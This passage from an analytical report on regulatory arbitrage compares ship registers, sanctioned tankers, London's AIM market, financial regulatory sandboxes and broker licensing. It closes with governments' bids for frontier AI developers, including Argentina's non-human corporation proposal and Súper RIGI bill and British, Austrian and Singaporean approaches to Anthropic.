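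This ranking adjusts for the size of the register, unlike a count of scandals. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the white list for years, along with other open registers such as Malta, Cyprus and the Bahamas. Panama dropped to the grey list in 2023. The black list published in 2024 included Cameroon, Tanzania, Togo and the Comoros, whose government disowns the gambling licences sold on Anjouan. All of these black-listed registers except Cameroon's had also been open to foreign owners for years, so openness alone doesn't explain a bad record.

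The lists affect where owners register. A ship that the Paris MoU classes as low-risk can go two or three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship faces one about every six months. A ship can be low-risk only if its flag is on the white list. European ports can ban a ship with a black-listed flag after its third detention in three years. The owner of a sound ship that trades with Europe would therefore lose time and money by moving to a black-listed register, while an owner who never sends ships there would lose much less.

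This gives the large open registers a reason to keep bad ships out, and Morrison and White's theory suggests that careful owners would then prefer them. But we can't tell from the lists how much of a register's record comes from the ships it attracts and how much from its own inspections and rules. Detention rates also depend on a ship's age and type, and port inspectors target riskier ships. Comparing the same ship under two flags would help separate these causes.

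### Sanctioned tankers

Many tankers under sanctions have changed flag. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil, but a large fleet of mostly ageing tankers kept carrying it. The United States, the EU and Britain then sanctioned individual ships.

In 2024 dozens of tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, moved from Liberia's register to Gabon's, which had been small. That October, Panama made it easier by decree to expel sanctioned ships. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on the company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's register. By then tankers were moving to even smaller registers, including those of Sierra Leone, the Comoros and Gambia. In November 2025 Gambia removed 72 tankers, saying they had used fraudulent certificates.

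The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group based in Finland, counted 85 ships that had changed flag at least twice within six months of coming under sanctions. It also found six registers that had no tankers from Russia's shadow fleet before the invasion of Ukraine but had at least ten each, and 162 in total, by September 2025.

Some ships no longer had a genuine flag. Fraudsters sold registration certificates in the names of countries that had never agreed to register the ships, and some of those countries had no international register. The same research group counted 113 tankers that used a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025 while carrying Russian oil. It counted 90 in September, about six times as many as in December 2024.

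A ship flying a false flag risks being boarded, because international law allows a navy to board a ship that has no nationality. The tanker Bella 1 was falsely claiming to be registered in Guyana when the US Coast Guard tried to stop it near Venezuela in December 2025. It fled across the Atlantic and appeared on Russia's register under the name Marinera, but American forces seized it in January 2026.

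These ships are the clearest example of both selection and displacement among the industries compared so far. They were already under sanctions when they moved, so their new registers weren't the cause. The larger registers also pushed them out, which removed the usual drawback of moving to a lighter one. A sound tanker that leaves Liberia's register gives up easier access to ports, which an expelled tanker has already lost. Even a doubtful certificate is then worth having, like a gambling licence from Anjouan.

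However, governments sanction a tanker because of its cargo or owner, so sanctions don't measure safety. Some of Sovcomflot's ships were modern and well maintained. Many other tankers in the shadow fleet are old and have doubtful insurance, but it would take inspection records to show whether the ships that moved to small registers were in worse condition than those that stayed in large ones.

### London's lightly regulated stock market

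The London Stock Exchange opened its Alternative Investment Market (AIM) in 1995 for smaller companies that found its Main Market too expensive. To join, a company must hire a nominated adviser, usually a bank or corporate finance firm, to confirm its suitability. The exchange regulates the advisers but doesn't review the companies' admission documents. Companies choose and pay their advisers, who compete for the work, so the advisers face much the same temptation to approve unsuitable applicants as the private companies that used to sell gambling licences in Curaçao.

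AIM was very successful at attracting companies. In 2006 newly listed companies raised more money there than on NASDAQ, the American exchange. Arcot, Black and Owen's *From Local to Global* (2007), a study commissioned by the London exchange, credits this partly to rules designed for smaller companies. A 2008 estimate put the yearly cost of a listing at about $147,000 on AIM and $2 million on NASDAQ for a company that had raised $50 million. A saving that large could attract a well-run small company.

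Gerakos, Lang and Maffett (2013), in *Post-listing performance and private sector regulation*, studied what happened to the investors. Their sample was 1,601 companies that joined AIM and raised money between 1995 and 2008. They matched 1,241 of these, each with a company that was within $25 million of it in size and had listed within a year of it on a more strictly regulated market. Most of the matches were on American markets, with 688 on NASDAQ and 482 on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for shares in smaller companies. The other 71 were on London's Main Market.

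| Change in share value after listing | AIM companies | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average after 12 months | −12.6% | +21.2% |
| Average after 24 months | −30.8% | +15.8% |
| Median after 24 months | −56.6% | −11.1% |

Adjusted for size, industry, year and other differences, AIM companies were still 43 to 46 percentage points behind after two years. They did worse than companies on each of the three other markets, and in 13 of the 14 years. They were also less likely to triple in value, so investors weren't accepting poor average returns in exchange for a better chance of a big win.

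AIM companies also failed sooner. Gerakos and colleagues counted a company as failed if its shares stopped trading after falling in price over the previous 60 trading days. By this rough measure, the typical AIM company survived about 60 per cent less time than a matched company.

In 2007 Roel Campos, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that 30 per cent of companies listing on AIM were gone within a year and compared the market to a casino. The London Stock Exchange, which runs AIM, replied that the failure rate was closer to 3 per cent, similar to other exchanges'. Gerakos and colleagues say it is unclear what analysis, if any, supported either figure. Their results don't give a yearly rate to compare with the 3 per cent, but they contradict the claim that AIM's failure rate was similar to other exchanges'.

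Poor returns mean investors paid too much for the shares, not necessarily that managers were careless. The accounts provide more direct evidence of conduct. AIM companies made more use than the matched companies of accounting adjustments that raised reported profits around the time of listing, and these adjustments reversed more sharply the next year. The AIM companies that used them most had the worst returns. AIM companies with more small investors also did worse, which fits Sinn's point about customers who can't judge quality.

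The study doesn't separate the effect of AIM's lighter rules from the effect of which companies chose to list there. Dishonest managers may have sought out AIM, or ordinary managers may have exaggerated their profits because nobody stopped them. Matching companies by size and date doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since two companies of the same size can have very different managers. Gerakos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe how the same companies would have done under stricter rules.

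Changes in AIM's rules suggest that oversight mattered, but they don't show how it worked. In 2007 the exchange clarified what it expected of advisers. Companies that joined before then were 42 percentage points behind the matched companies after 18 months, and those that joined later were 22 points behind, though the financial crisis makes this comparison unreliable. In 2005 the exchange had also tightened its rules for companies that held little but cash, after accusations that founders were draining the money through fees. The gap for such companies then narrowed from 53 points to 35, about the same as for other AIM companies. Both comparisons are between different groups of companies, so the exchange may have kept out bad companies or made the ones it admitted behave better.

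Forty American companies that bypassed their home exchanges and listed directly on AIM had lower returns and failed more often than similar American companies that listed at home. This is closer to a comparison of companies that moved with companies that stayed, but it covers them only after they listed, when AIM's rules could already have affected the ones that moved.

Other companies moved between London's own markets. From 1998 to 2008, 271 companies moved down from the Main Market to AIM, and only 76 moved up. Gerakos and colleagues conclude that struggling companies used AIM as a refuge more often than successful ones used it as a step towards the Main Market. But when smaller companies moved to lighter regulation, their shares fell by about 4 per cent on the announcement and recovered after the move, and their business results later improved. For some companies, the stricter rules may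 have cost more than they were worth.

These results describe AIM's first 14 years. Chan (2026), in *Delegated Gatekeepers and a Case Study of the Alternative Investment Market (AIM)*, argues that the old criticisms of nominated advisers no longer reflect how the market has developed. The London Stock Exchange still sees AIM as a way to attract more listings to Britain. In November 2025 it described reforming AIM as a way to make the country's markets more competitive. In June 2026 it proposed new rules for companies and advisers, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, responded in *Proposed Amendments to the AIM Rules (AIM Notices 62 and 63)* (2026).

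## Which safeguards kept careless firms out

In the simple model, a firm chooses a light licence when it saves more in compliance costs than it loses in licence value and moving costs. A safeguard can change any of these amounts or make the lighter regulator more likely to refuse the firm.

| Safeguard | Main cases | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-market rule | Britain's 2014 gambling law, port inspections | Firms that obey the law gain little by moving | Websites can ignore it |
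| Common standard with outside review | EU crypto licence | Reviewers found that Malta had licensed a firm too early | Reviewers could only make recommendations |
| Substance requirement | Estonia in 2020 and 2022 | The first attempt failed, the second removed shell companies | A rich firm can buy offices and directors |
| State-issued licence | Curaçao's 2024 law | The regulator rejected 139 applications but approved others with questions outstanding | Few staff, and a cheaper rival in Anjouan |
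| Ban on switching during enforcement | American banks since 2010 | Troubled banks can't freely change supervisors | A firm can leave before officials act |
| Blacklist | Tax havens in 2000, ship registers | Havens tightened their laws within ten years | Nobody blacklists powerful countries |
| Refusal by gatekeepers | Banks, payment processors | BitBay lost its last Polish bank and left Poland | The same owners can continue abroad |
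| Public record of penalties | American brokers | Clients can look up a broker's past | The record may not cover other regulators' licences |

### Rules set where the customers are

A host-market rule makes a licence from a lax jurisdiction less valuable, and it doesn't need that jurisdiction's cooperation. The rule works best when the customers' country controls something the firm needs. Ships have to enter ports, for example, and FTX's Japanese exchange held its assets in Japan. An online casino needs nothing comparable in Britain, so it can more easily ignore the 2014 law.

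Exemptions can also weaken these rules. EU law lets a foreign crypto firm serve a European customer without an EU licence if the customer approached the firm first. The EBA found that some firms misused this exemption, and warned that supervisors may lack ways to spot unlicensed firms early. Unlicensed firms avoid the cost of complying and can undercut licensed competitors, so a host-market rule that nobody enforces puts careful firms at a disadvantage.

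### Stricter tests for a home licence

A common standard should leave a careless firm with less to save by moving, but only if officials apply it the same way. In the United States, state and federal examiners take turns examining the same banks under identical rules, but they apply those rules differently. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported lower-quality loans and other assets under federal supervision. Taking turns therefore exposes problems that a lenient supervisor would have missed, though state examiners partly offset the federal downgrades by raising ratings more often.

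American bank examination is a stronger check than Europe's reviews of crypto licensing because each examiner sees the bank's books and can change its rating. ESMA reviewed Malta's decision to license a crypto firm only after the firm had its licence. A review can keep a careless firm out only if the reviewer can see the application and stop the licence.

A substance requirement, which obliges firms to have real directors and offices, raises costs for careful and careless firms alike. It mainly removes companies that have little except a licence, and only if officials check that firms comply. Estonia's 2022 law removed such companies because officials interviewed directors, though it didn't stop zondacrypto.

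Replacing private licence sellers with a public regulator removes the sellers' reason to approve everyone, but the regulator also needs enough staff to investigate and a government willing to lose applicants. Estonia, Malta and Alderney always had public regulators, and all three licensed firms that later caused serious harm.

### Stopping firms from escaping their records

A ban on switching regulators stops a firm already in trouble from moving to a licence with lighter rules. The ban has to apply even when enforcement is only planned, as Colonial Bank's case showed, and it has to cover every regulator the firm could move to.

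The last condition is hard to meet even within one country. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers, while the states license people who sell insurance. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, describe a broker whom FINRA barred in 2008. FINRA alleged that he had lost clients' money and sent them false statements to stop them withdrawing the rest. Two years later the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and effectively barred him from that business too. In July 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance licence in Florida, which allowed him to sell life insurance and annuities, contracts that people often buy with their retirement savings.

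Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history on FINRA's website, BrokerCheck. Honigsberg and colleagues had to combine data from state websites and public records requests to trace insurance sellers. Few customers would do that, and most don't know that different regulators oversee the people who offer them financial advice.

Records of refusals also omit firms that withdraw their applications. The EBA found that some crypto firms left the market after officials began an on-site inspection. The EBA's central database on money-laundering controls, EuReCA, helps supervisors share what they know about a firm, but customers can't consult it.

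A reputation for refusing applicants may discourage weak firms from applying. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also registers crypto firms, approved 13 in the year to April 2026 and rejected one, according to City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance*. It had rejected nine the year before. Applications fell from 27 to 22, perhaps because the earlier refusals put firms off. But some firms may have been waiting for Britain's new crypto licence, which would open to applications in September 2026.

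### Blacklists and refusals by banks

A blacklist reduces the value of every licence from a jurisdiction, which gives its government a reason to act. The government's response depends on what the list measures. The US Treasury dropped its warning about Antigua once Antigua had improved its law, although Allen Stanford's fraud continued. Europe's ranking of ship registers counts ship detentions, so a register can't improve its position just by rewriting its rules.

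Like the newspaper warnings discussed earlier, a blacklist can drive out the careful firms first. Banks and payment processors can avoid this problem by judging each firm separately, but in the shell company experiments, most banks barely distinguished between safe and risky applicants. A refusal can also come at a bad time for existing customers, as it did when Full Tilt Poker lost its payment processors. Refusing a firm protects its customers only if the bank or processor has good information and faces a penalty for ignoring it, and a supervisor secures the money the firm already holds.

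### Britain's regulatory sandbox

In 2016 the FCA opened the world's first regulatory sandbox, a scheme that let firms try out new financial products on a small number of real customers under close supervision. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains how the trials work. Each firm gets a case officer, who helps design and supervise the test. Most start-ups need a restricted licence, which limits them to the amount of business in their test plan. Every firm must have a plan for ending the test at any point while minimising harm to customers. Officials add safeguards to suit the product, such as extra capital or a human adviser to check automated advice. They required many firms that sent money abroad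 using digital currencies to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost.

These limits reduce what a careless firm could gain from misconduct, and free guidance lowers a careful firm's compliance costs. The sandbox could therefore help the start-up in the earlier example, which had careful engineers but no compliance department.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* sets five conditions that applicants must meet. The product must be for the British market, be genuinely new and benefit consumers. The firm must also be ready to test it and need the FCA's support. A large compliance department counts against an applicant, because such a firm needs less help. It also counts against an applicant if the product helps people get round regulations or taxes, or if the firm can't compensate customers when something goes wrong.

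The FCA accepted about a third of applicants to its sandbox when it admitted firms in cohorts. Since then, firms have been able to apply at any time, and the acceptance rate has varied widely. The figures come from the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
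|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some recent applications may still be awaiting a decision, so the latest rate could rise.

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that the FCA kept out careless firms, because many of those it turned away may have been careful. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the most common reasons for refusal in 2025–26 were that the firm didn't need the sandbox (59 per cent) and that its product wasn't innovative enough (58 per cent), and an applicant could fail on both. The FCA also supported about as many firms as in the previous year, although applications had nearly tripled.

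The sandbox also provides little evidence on whether good supervision attracts firms from abroad. In 2025, 91 per cent of the firms applying to the sandbox or a related advice service were British, and 87 per cent were start-ups with fewer than ten employees (FCA, *Innovation Insights*). But the sandbox does show that a regulator can attract applicants by offering help and supervision together. In 2026, 199 firms applied for the second round of a separate sandbox for AI products, 51 per cent more than for the first (Duncan 2026, *FCA reveals details of second Supercharged Sandbox group with support from Anthropic*).

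### Why admitted firms may have raised more money

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering the sandbox, were more likely to survive and obtained more patents. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a column on an earlier version of the study, puts the gain at about $700,000 over two years. A firm's chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1 to 9.2 per cent.

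The study compares firms that had already entered with firms that entered later. The FCA eventually admitted both groups, so the gain can't simply reflect a difference between admitted and rejected firms. Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a firm has to be ready for real customers before it enters, and start-ups often look for investors at that stage anyway.

Hellmann and colleagues tried to separate screening from any benefit of taking part. They matched 38 admitted firms with 38 other start-ups founded in the same industry and year. The admitted firms raised money in 17.4 per cent of quarters and the others in 12.8 per cent. But the admitted firms' rate fell from 19.6 per cent before entry to 16.2 per cent afterwards. In a slightly larger sample, the admitted firms had about twice as many employees as the matched firms but did not grow significantly after entry.

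This suggests that the sandbox mostly attracted or selected firms that were already stronger. Hellmann and colleagues can't tell which, because they have no data on rejected applicants. Much like Cornelli and colleagues, they also compared admitted firms only with each other, but they found no significant gain. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in the statistical models. Their samples are also small enough that a real gain of 15 per cent could go undetected.

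If the gain is real, supervision may explain some of it. Cornelli and colleagues found that the gain was smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law, which fits the idea that the others learned more from their case officers. They also found that more of the money came from foreigners and first-time investors, who had the least information about the firms. Those investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality.

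Firms saw the value of publicity. For *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, Fahy (2022) interviewed senior managers at 21 financial technology firms, 15 of which had taken part in the sandbox. Ten said they wanted to improve their firm's reputation, and one called inclusion in the published list "absolutely gold for a start-up". But 13 mentioned complying with the law or getting to market faster, and in a separate questionnaire only 8 of 36 firms mentioned reputation. The FCA publishes the names of admitted firms but warns on its *Regulatory Sandbox* page for climate products that "acceptance is not an endorsement".

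Screening is the best-supported explanation for why admitted firms looked stronger than others. Publicity is a good explanation for the new investors, but better supervision would also explain them if investors knew about it. None of these studies measured harm to customers. EMARKETER's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* reports that 22 per cent of participants had gone out of business, but a start-up can close without treating anyone badly. A better test of the FCA's screening would compare later complaints and losses at admitted firms with those at firms it refused.

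### When tighter rules move the problem

Payeer, BC.Game and the sanctioned tankers all kept operating under another jurisdiction after the first one acted against them. These are individual cases, but Honigsberg and colleagues measured the same pattern among thousands of American brokers.

In 2018 FINRA proposed requiring brokerages to get its approval before hiring brokers with a long history of misconduct. The next year it proposed restrictions on firms that employed unusually many such brokers, including making some of these firms set money aside for customers' claims. Honigsberg and colleagues compared the brokers these rules targeted with others at the same firm and in the same county who had similar licences but didn't meet FINRA's definition. The targeted brokers became significantly more likely to give up their FINRA registration after 2018. Of those who left, 98 per cent were still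 licensed to sell insurance.

Most brokers who moved into insurance already had a licence to sell it. In the year after serious misconduct, a broker with no other licence was 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points more likely to leave FINRA's register, compared with almost 36 points for a broker who could also sell insurance. Brokers were also more likely to move into insurance in states whose insurance regulator had a small budget and imposed few fines for the number of people it supervised.

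Of the former brokers who moved to insurance, 92 per cent were licensed to sell annuities. Fewer than 15 per cent could sell home or similar insurance, which is less risky and could have made the move an improvement. Those who had committed misconduct as brokers continued to have higher rates of misconduct in insurance. Honigsberg and colleagues conclude that the main effect of FINRA's rules was arguably to put the targeted brokers under less supervision than before.

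Stricter rules do not always make careless firms move, however. Such firms move when they have a usable alternative and a business worth continuing. Brokers without a second licence mostly stayed, and many of the Estonian companies that lost their crypto licences had no business to move.

Firms usually gain less by moving when the customer's jurisdiction sets the rules, but a seller can sometimes avoid those rules without moving, as the brokers show. American law treats some annuities as insurance even though their returns depend on share prices. A broker who leaves FINRA can therefore sell a similar investment to the same client in the same town, under a different regulator. To prevent this, the rules have to cover similar products as well as everyone who serves customers in the territory.

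### How licensers are paid and who bears the harm

A licenser that earns a fee from each approval loses money when it refuses an applicant. Suppose the fee is *F*, the chance that the firm fails is *p*, its customers would then lose *H*, and a share *s* of those customers live in the licenser's own territory. A government that cares only about its revenue and its own residents gains from approving the firm when

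*F* > *s* × *p* × *H*

Suppose a firm pays a €50,000 licence fee and has a 10 per cent chance of losing its customers €5 million, an expected loss of €500,000. A government that counts only local losses would approve the firm if 1 per cent of the customers were local, because the expected local loss of €5,000 is less than the fee. It would refuse if 20 per cent were local, because that loss would rise to €100,000. A private licence seller that bears none of the harm would approve the firm in both cases.

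Curaçao's former master licence holders and AIM's nominated advisers both had this incentive. The FCA's sandbox is closer to the opposite case, because an applicant's product must be for British customers.

Weak supervision has causes other than fees. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the leniency of American state bank supervisors to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. Because deposit insurance is federal, other states' banks help pay when a bank fails. The researchers found no support for corruption or the hope of a banking job as explanations. State regulators disputed the study, partly because two of its four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

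Insurance regulation may suffer from closer ties to the industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* that more than one in ten of the state legislators who oversee insurance had sold it or still did.

Some licensers are selective even though they depend on fees and most of the harm from a careless firm would fall elsewhere. They include the privately run Liberian and Marshallese ship registers and the Isle of Man's gambling regulator, all of which had a reputation to lose. In the example, suppose the government has 1,000 other licence holders and a scandal would drive away 2 per cent of them, costing it €1 million a year in fees. If licensing the applicant carries a 10 per cent chance of a scandal, the expected cost is €100,000 a year, so the government gains by refusing even if none of the applicant's customers are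 local.

A licence's reputation can keep careless firms out only if firms lose something when that reputation suffers. Shipowners do because of port inspections, but Anjouan's licence holders lose little as long as payment companies accept their certificates.

A regulator can supervise badly even when the harm falls on people in its own country. The US Securities and Exchange Commission isn't paid for each firm it approves, and Allen Stanford's brokerage sold to Americans, but the agency was slow to stop him.

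## The bids for frontier AI developers

Unlike online casinos, frontier AI developers need scarce researchers, billions of dollars, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Governments have therefore offered them electricity, land, capital, tax breaks and legal certainty as well as lighter rules, often in the same package.

Only some of these offers could cause adverse selection. Cheap electricity saves a careful developer as much as a careless one, but a promise not to regulate AI is worth more to a developer that would otherwise have to change its practices.

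### Argentina and the non-human corporation

In a *Financial Times* article on 4 June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, invited the world's AI companies to Buenos Aires. They promised to keep AI "unregulated", create a new kind of company called the non-human corporation, and offer an attractive tax regime, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). They hoped the city would become for AI what Amsterdam was for shipping in the 17th century, when the Dutch East India Company gave its investors limited liability.

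Milei's promise to leave AI unregulated is about as clear an offer of light regulation as a government can make, but it isn't binding. Argentina has no comprehensive AI law to relax, so he was promising not to pass one, and his successor could pass one anyway. Argentina also lacks Delaware's reason to keep its word, since its budget doesn't depend on the companies it is courting.

The non-human corporation would need a new law. In May the government had sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. Sturzenegger told a Senate committee that the bill would allow two kinds of automated company, as Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026) reports. One is a corporation managed by software or robots. The other is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which would be managed by AI and could hire people for specific tasks. He admitted that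 nobody knew whether the idea would work, but thought it worth trying.

Milei's case rests on limited liability, which means a company's owners can lose only what they put into it. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that he cited a 2023 ruling by a federal court in California that a DAO could count as a general partnership, whose members have to pay its debts themselves. Milei also wrote that shareholders could choose which corporate governance law applied to them, but that companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners.

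The bill would still require people to fill some roles in a "non-human corporation". According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human legal representative for some acts, a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. These requirements may not achieve much if companies can simply hire people to fill the posts, as Estonia's crypto firms did with local contact persons.

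The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that prison deters human executives but not software. Milei replied that the law already punishes ordinary companies with fines, loss of assets and dissolution, and that legal status would make AI-run companies easier to regulate (Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). Those penalties deter a company only if it has enough to lose. Like the bank in Sinn's example, an AI-run company with almost no capital would have little reason to be careful, and by the time it failed, the people behind it could already have taken out the profits.

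That is why the pledge to identify ultimate owners is important, but the bill may not fulfil it. The programmer Maximiliano Firtman found the bill's wording on ownership unclear and saw no tax cut in it, according to Buenos Aires Times' *A robot oasis and billionaire’s playground in Argentina?* (2026). In a joint statement, FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026), civil society groups complain that the reform makes it less clear who the real owner is, though they were campaigning against several of the government's bills at once. Still, the shell company experiments showed that an ownership rule achieves little when the people who form companies don't apply it, and the rule is harder to apply to a company without shareholders.

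In August the government retreated when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that somebody would have to be responsible for every automated company, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She first spoke of human beings, but then of a management body that included at least one competent legal entity. A legal entity can be another company, so under the second version an investigator might trace an AI-run company only as far as a shell company.

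The companies reform was still a bill on 27 September, when EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) quoted experts calling it an unprecedented leap into the void. *Diputados sesionará dos veces a mediados de diciembre* (Balza, 2026) does not list it among the bills for the lower house's mid-December sessions.

A frontier AI developer would gain little from this reform, since it already has directors, shareholders and limited liability. The non-human corporation would be more useful to people who want to run a business through AI agents, including some who don't want to answer for what the agents do. So any adverse selection would probably occur among companies that use AI rather than those that train it.

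### Argentina's tax bill

The government's other bill, the Súper RIGI, would create an investment scheme for industries that Argentina doesn't yet have, or has only on an experimental scale, including AI, data centres, semiconductors, electric vehicles and batteries. The scheme is a more generous version of the RIGI, which began in 2024. DLA Piper's *Súper RIGI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the bill as the government submitted it, compares the terms of the two schemes.

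| Term | Súper RIGI bill | Original RIGI | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment per project | $1 billion | $200 million | None |
| Share of the minimum due within two years | 20% | 40% | None |
| Income tax | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Employer's social security contributions for new jobs | 10% | Ordinary rate | 20.4% to 26.4% |

A project would also pay no import or export duties, and its tax, customs, social security and foreign exchange rules could not get worse for 30 years. The investor could take disputes with the government to arbitrators outside Argentina, none of whom could be Argentine. These terms protect investors if the government changes its policies, as Argentine governments have often done. On 21 November 2026 the country's risk index stood at 1,070 points, meaning lenders wanted about 10.7 percentage points more interest from Argentina than from the United States.

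None of these terms is a lighter safety rule, but one guarantee could affect safety. It would let a project keep operating unless a court ordered otherwise, so a future AI regulator might be unable to halt work at a data centre quickly. *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI* (Premici, 2026), a hostile article in the newspaper El Destape, describes the 30-year freeze as covering any economic or environmental law that would reduce a project's profits, which might include AI safety rules. DLA Piper goes through the bill term by term and lists only the four areas above.

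The $1 billion minimum would keep out the empty companies that filled Estonia's crypto register, but also careful start-ups. A developer that built a data centre in Patagonia would find it harder to leave than an online casino would if the rules tightened. Argentina could then threaten to close the data centre, although the bill's guarantees would limit that threat.

The bill's tax rate may save the biggest companies less than it appears to. Many countries now apply a global minimum tax, which lets a parent company's home government collect the difference if a subsidiary abroad pays less than the minimum. The bill withdraws its income tax benefits to the extent that they would only shift tax revenue from Argentina to a foreign government. DLA Piper therefore advises each investor to calculate how much of the benefit would remain.

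The bill would also make Argentina's provinces compete with each other. A data centre, unlike a mine, can go almost anywhere, and the national benefits apply only in provinces that sign up. Those provinces must cap their turnover tax at 0.5 per cent and can add their own incentives.

The lower house passed the Súper RIGI on 24 June 2026 by 130 votes to 106. It then stalled in the Senate, where the government has no majority. To win over allied parties, the government agreed to require large data centres to have their own electrical substations (M24Digital's *Super-RIGI* (2026)). It also accepted a 20 per cent target for local suppliers, "subject to market conditions". Senate committees approved the amended text on 20 November. The bill was one of eleven on the agenda for Congress's extraordinary sessions in December, according to Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y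 más*. Balza reports that it was still before the Senate on 4 December and that, because of the amendments, it has to go back to the lower house, which has planned a session for 17 December.

### Who has put money into Argentina

OpenAI has come closest. In October 2025 it signed a letter of intent with an energy company, Sur Energy, for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. Sur Energy was to lead the construction, with OpenAI as a likely customer. A letter of intent doesn't commit anyone to spend money, and a columnist for the Buenos Aires Times still called the deal "supposed" the following June. Milei's promise of unregulated AI can't have prompted the letter, because his article appeared eight months later, though his general hostility to regulation was already well known.

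Early in his presidency, Milei sought out Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. The investor Peter Thiel has met Milei, moved his family to Argentina and bought a mansion in Buenos Aires, but he doesn't run a frontier AI developer.

The original RIGI provides a rough test of whether tax breaks are enough, because technology companies could apply for it too. By May 2026 the government had approved 16 projects worth about $30 billion, and another 22 were waiting. The projects that DLA Piper names are in mining, oil and gas, power, steel, fertiliser and transport, and none is a data centre or an AI project. The approved projects had brought in only $762 million of foreign currency by March 2026, about 2.5 per cent of the total, partly because mines and pipelines take years to build.

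No frontier AI developer is known to have made a binding commitment in Argentina, but the offer is only six months old and its most valuable part isn't yet law.

### Britain, Austria and Singapore approach Anthropic

Other governments have courted a single developer, Anthropic, without offering to regulate it less. Britain's opportunity came after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the US government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Shah (2026), in *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says*, reports that British officials drew up proposals, ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock listing, to present to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, when he visited in late May.

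In mid-April, Anthropic announced a larger London office with room for about 800 people. The company mentioned Britain's AI talent and British institutions' understanding of AI safety. The announcement came days after news of the British proposals and weeks before Amodei's visit, but companies take months to find and lease a building of that size, so the expansion was probably already under way. There is no public sign of a London listing.

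Anthropic stayed in the United States as the dispute continued. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one version of the designation unconstitutional, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

In June the US government gave Anthropic a stronger reason to consider moving. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter dated 12 June, and the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the letter the most aggressive federal intervention against a leading generative AI company so far. The restriction meant that Anthropic lost customers abroad because it was based in the US.

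Austria responded with a letter to the EU's technology commissioner, quoted in The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). In it, Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, proposed exploring the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU. He offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. He didn't explain how the EU could do this, and he acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible.

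The curbs did not last long enough to test the idea. *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that the United States was reopening access by 1 July. Nothing public has come of Austria's letter. Pröll's offer of market access also had limited value, because Anthropic could serve European customers from California whenever the US government allowed it. It is also unclear whether the US government would have let the company leave.

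In October 2026 Anthropic opened an office in Singapore, its fifth in the Asia-Pacific region, and signed a memorandum of understanding with the country's digital ministry. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides plan technical exchanges on evaluating models, setting testing standards and responding to incidents. Anthropic also offered to help train workers and to share data on how people use AI. Neither side stated a sum of money or a number of jobs.

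The company had commercial reasons to be in Singapore. More than 1,500 engineers at the government's technology agency use its coding tool, and the bank DBS and the state investment fund GIC are introducing its models. OpenAI has invested more in the country, though a comparable safety agreement was not the main attraction. In May it announced an applied AI laboratory there, with S$300 million (about $235 million) and roughly 200 jobs.

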